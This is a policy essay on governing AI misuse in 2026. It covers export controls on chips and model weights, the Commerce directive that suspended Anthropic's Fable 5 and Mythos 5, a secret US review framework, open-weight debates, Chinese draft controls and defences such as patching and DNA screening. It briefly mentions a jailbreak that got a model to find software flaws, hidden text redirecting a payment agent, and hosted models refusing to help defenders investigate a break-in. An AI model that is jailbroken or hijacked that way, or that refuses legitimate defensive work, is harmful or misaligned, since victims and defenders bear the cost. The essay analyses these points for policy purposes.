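Since 2022 the United States has also restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, although it has repeatedly changed which chips it restricts. These controls can make training from scratch slower and more expensive, so they mainly affect states and large companies. They don't stop a criminal in the US from modifying a published model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the US should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims and have serious unintended consequences. Whether chip controls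 fit that description depends on their aim, since they could plausibly delay a rival state's largest training runs but are a poor way to prevent fraud.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that placed export controls on the weights of certain closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish the weights.

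### The June directive against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

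Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the concern as a possible jailbreak. Anthropic understood that somebody had got Fable 5 to find software flaws by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the problems. It objected that other public models could do the same and that defenders use this ability every day. It also argued that a general standard of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

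The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export", but only if that access "releases" the technology. Regulators have usually taken "releases" to mean transferring something like source code. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights. Regulators had also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

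The government's best reply is that users can copy a hosted model by distillation. The Harvard essay responds that people can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that program as a deemed export. The comparison is good, though large-scale distillation has made the government's worry more than theoretical. Even so, that worry would justify limits on bulk querying much more easily than a ban on every foreign user.

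The department soon lifted its restrictions. Reddie (2026) describes a late-June letter that let named partners use Mythos 5 again, and Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that a June 30 letter ended the licence requirement for both models after 18 days.

The directive targeted customers who misuse a hosted model, not people who hijack deployed systems or build harmful ones. But it showed how much power a government has over hosted models, since one letter took two of them offline worldwide within hours. A letter could not do the same to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could download by November and which had matched Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests on simulated networks.

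### The unpublished review framework

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency to decide, using classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to help the government select those partners. The order states that the section setting out this arrangement doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing.

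Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. After the action against Anthropic, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government cleared a broad launch in July. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That may be legally accurate, but a company will probably treat a request as an order if it has just seen a competitor lose its two best models.

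The administration finished the detailed framework in August without publishing it. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that it applies only to closed American models with leading hacking skills. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished in September, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists basic uncertainties, including which models it covers. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two aren't independent judgements.)

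In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) adds that the administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the rules. Because the tests are secret, small companies can't prepare for them, and outsiders can't judge whether they measure anything useful.

The exemption for open-weight models is hard to defend as a safety measure. A provider can add safeguards to a hosted model after release, but nobody can patch or recall an open-weight model, so early testing is more valuable for open-weight models. One argument for the exemption is that hosted models usually gain new abilities first, so reviewing them warns the government what open-weight models will be able to do some months later. But the government would still need to test open-weight models to find out when they had gained those abilities. Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models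 would be a terrible idea, but that the same duties to reduce risk should apply to them.

### The case for restricting open weights

Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer has to predict what people will be able to do with a model for years after its release. Later improvements in fine-tuning or computing make the same copies more useful to attackers, so the developer has good reason to spend a few months testing the model before releasing it.

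Access to AI models can be restricted without a ban. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reject the choice between fully open and fully closed AI. In a later article, Petropoulos and colleagues propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In the highest tiers, only verified users might get the weights, and only for approved purposes. Developers currently make these decisions themselves. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by trying to make it dangerous, but within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

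The case for setting requirements on the release of model weights is strongest for biology. A single misuse could kill a very large number of people, and filtering the training data seems to produce a lasting safeguard with little loss of other abilities. A government could reasonably require such filtering, and a malicious fine-tuning test, before anyone publishes the weights of a model above a certain level of biological skill. The case is weak for ordinary fraud because the models already online are good enough for it.

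### The case for keeping them open

Legal restrictions on AI models only limit people who obey them. Rescorla argues that capable open-weight models are already so widely available that illicit users could easily get them, especially if only some countries impose restrictions. Just Security similarly argues that export controls would force developers to check every user's identity but do little about domestic misuse.

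The effect of a restriction in one country depends on the models published elsewhere. If the best foreign open-weight model is *m* months behind the best domestic one, a domestic ban delays attackers by about *m* months. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. For the United States, *m* is therefore close to zero, and a ban on American releases alone would hardly delay attackers. Just Security also warns that such a ban would push governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere towards Chinese models.

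Defenders need capable models too. Hugging Face investigated the break-in with GLM-5.2 after hosted models refused to help. Open weights also let independent researchers examine a model's internal state, which is one of the few ways to look for a backdoor. Rescorla wants trustworthy developers to publish good open-weight models because a firm that can choose only among models from developers it doesn't trust may end up running one with hidden behaviour.

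The argument from concentration of power is the hardest to answer with better safeguards. If only a few companies hold the best weights, those companies and the governments that can pressure them decide who can use advanced AI. With the Fable 5 directive, for example, customers around the world lost access because of a letter they had never seen. A firm with its own copy of an open-weight model would have been unaffected. Open weights also make it easier for customers to leave a hosted provider that charges too much or watches them too closely.

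Restrictions can't do much about abilities that are already available to download, and the arguments for openness are better there. They could do more about the next large increase in ability if the leading open-weight developers all accepted them, which mostly depends on China. Without China's cooperation, the case for American limits rests on the hope that other countries will follow.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

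The Trump administration considered action against Chinese models in 2026 but did not ban them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that officials had discussed limits on government purchases, security warnings and the Entity List, which would block American access to a company's technology without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

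Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had not put any of the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. Much of the debate over these models is about competition, censorship and copying. An Entity List entry would make law-abiding American companies stop using a model, but criminals would keep using it.

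China has more direct influence over the leading open-weight developers. On October 16 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

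Under the exemption, the draft wouldn't affect any model a criminal can already download. The licensing could matter more, because it might let Beijing delor block the release of a future model's weights. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but the draft doesn't require the ministry to refuse a licence for a model whose safeguards are easy to remove.

### Protection that works against both routes

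Rescorla recommends concentrating on the later stages of an attack, because nobody can reliably keep AI away from a determined and well-funded attacker. Faster patching is the clearest example in computer security. Suppose a criminal needs *a* days to turn a published fix into a working attack, and a firm takes *b* days to install the fix. If *b* is larger than *a*, the firm is exposed for

*b* − *a*

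days. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 14, that is four days. If AI reduces *a* to one day, the exposure grows to 13 days, and the firm would have to install the fix within five days to get back to four. Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. It also calls for more help with security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which often have few security staff. Patching protects servers and ordinary software far better than it protects an agent against prompt injection.

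For biological weapons, the equivalent is screening DNA orders. A company that makes DNA compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. The check works the same way whether the customer got advice from a jailbroken chatbot, a modified model or a textbook. Screening has gaps, because a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, split an order between several companies, or buy a machine that makes short pieces of DNA. Petropoulos and colleagues want stricter screening, and Rescorla would add controls on the raw materials for chemical and biological weapons.

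Stronger authentication would stop many versions of the invoice theft. Since October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to check before a transfer whether the payee's name matches the account, and to warn the payer if it doesn't. The warning would appear whether hidden text had redirected the agent or a fake email had fooled a clerk. But a hijacked agent may click past it, so a firm should block any mismatched payment until a person has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. A thief might still evade the check by opening an account in a name close to the supplier's.

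Criminal law also covers both routes. The executive order tells the attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers. These cases fall under existing laws on hacking, wire fraud and identity fraud. Prosecutors still have to find the criminal, who may be in a country that won't extradite.

### Whether the rules reduce attacks

There is very little evidence that any of these AI rules has reduced attacks. SB 53 is less than a year old, the US framework is secret, and China's controls are still a draft. Records of past attacks are also too incomplete to provide a baseline. A rise in reported incidents after a reporting law takes effect may only mean that companies have started reporting them.

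Rescorla cites one of the few relevant measurements, a 2026 paper by Cuevas and Ribeiro titled *Deepfake pornography is resilient to regulatory and platform shocks*. The result is discouraging, but it may apply more to building harmful systems than to hijacking deployed ones, because this abuse depends heavily on modified image models, which are easy to copy and replace. Some rules could also backfire. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that regulations meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk.

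If 1% of firms lose money to an AI-assisted theft each year and a new standard for agents cuts this to 0.8%, a trial would need about 35,000 firms with the standard and 35,000 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No single firm or AI company could run such a trial, but a large insurer or a group of banks might, by requiring the standard for some randomly chosen customers a year before the rest. Even a trial of that size wouldn't work for rare disasters such as a biological attack, so governments will have to rely on tests of each safeguard, such as sending DNA companies disguised orders to see how many they catch.
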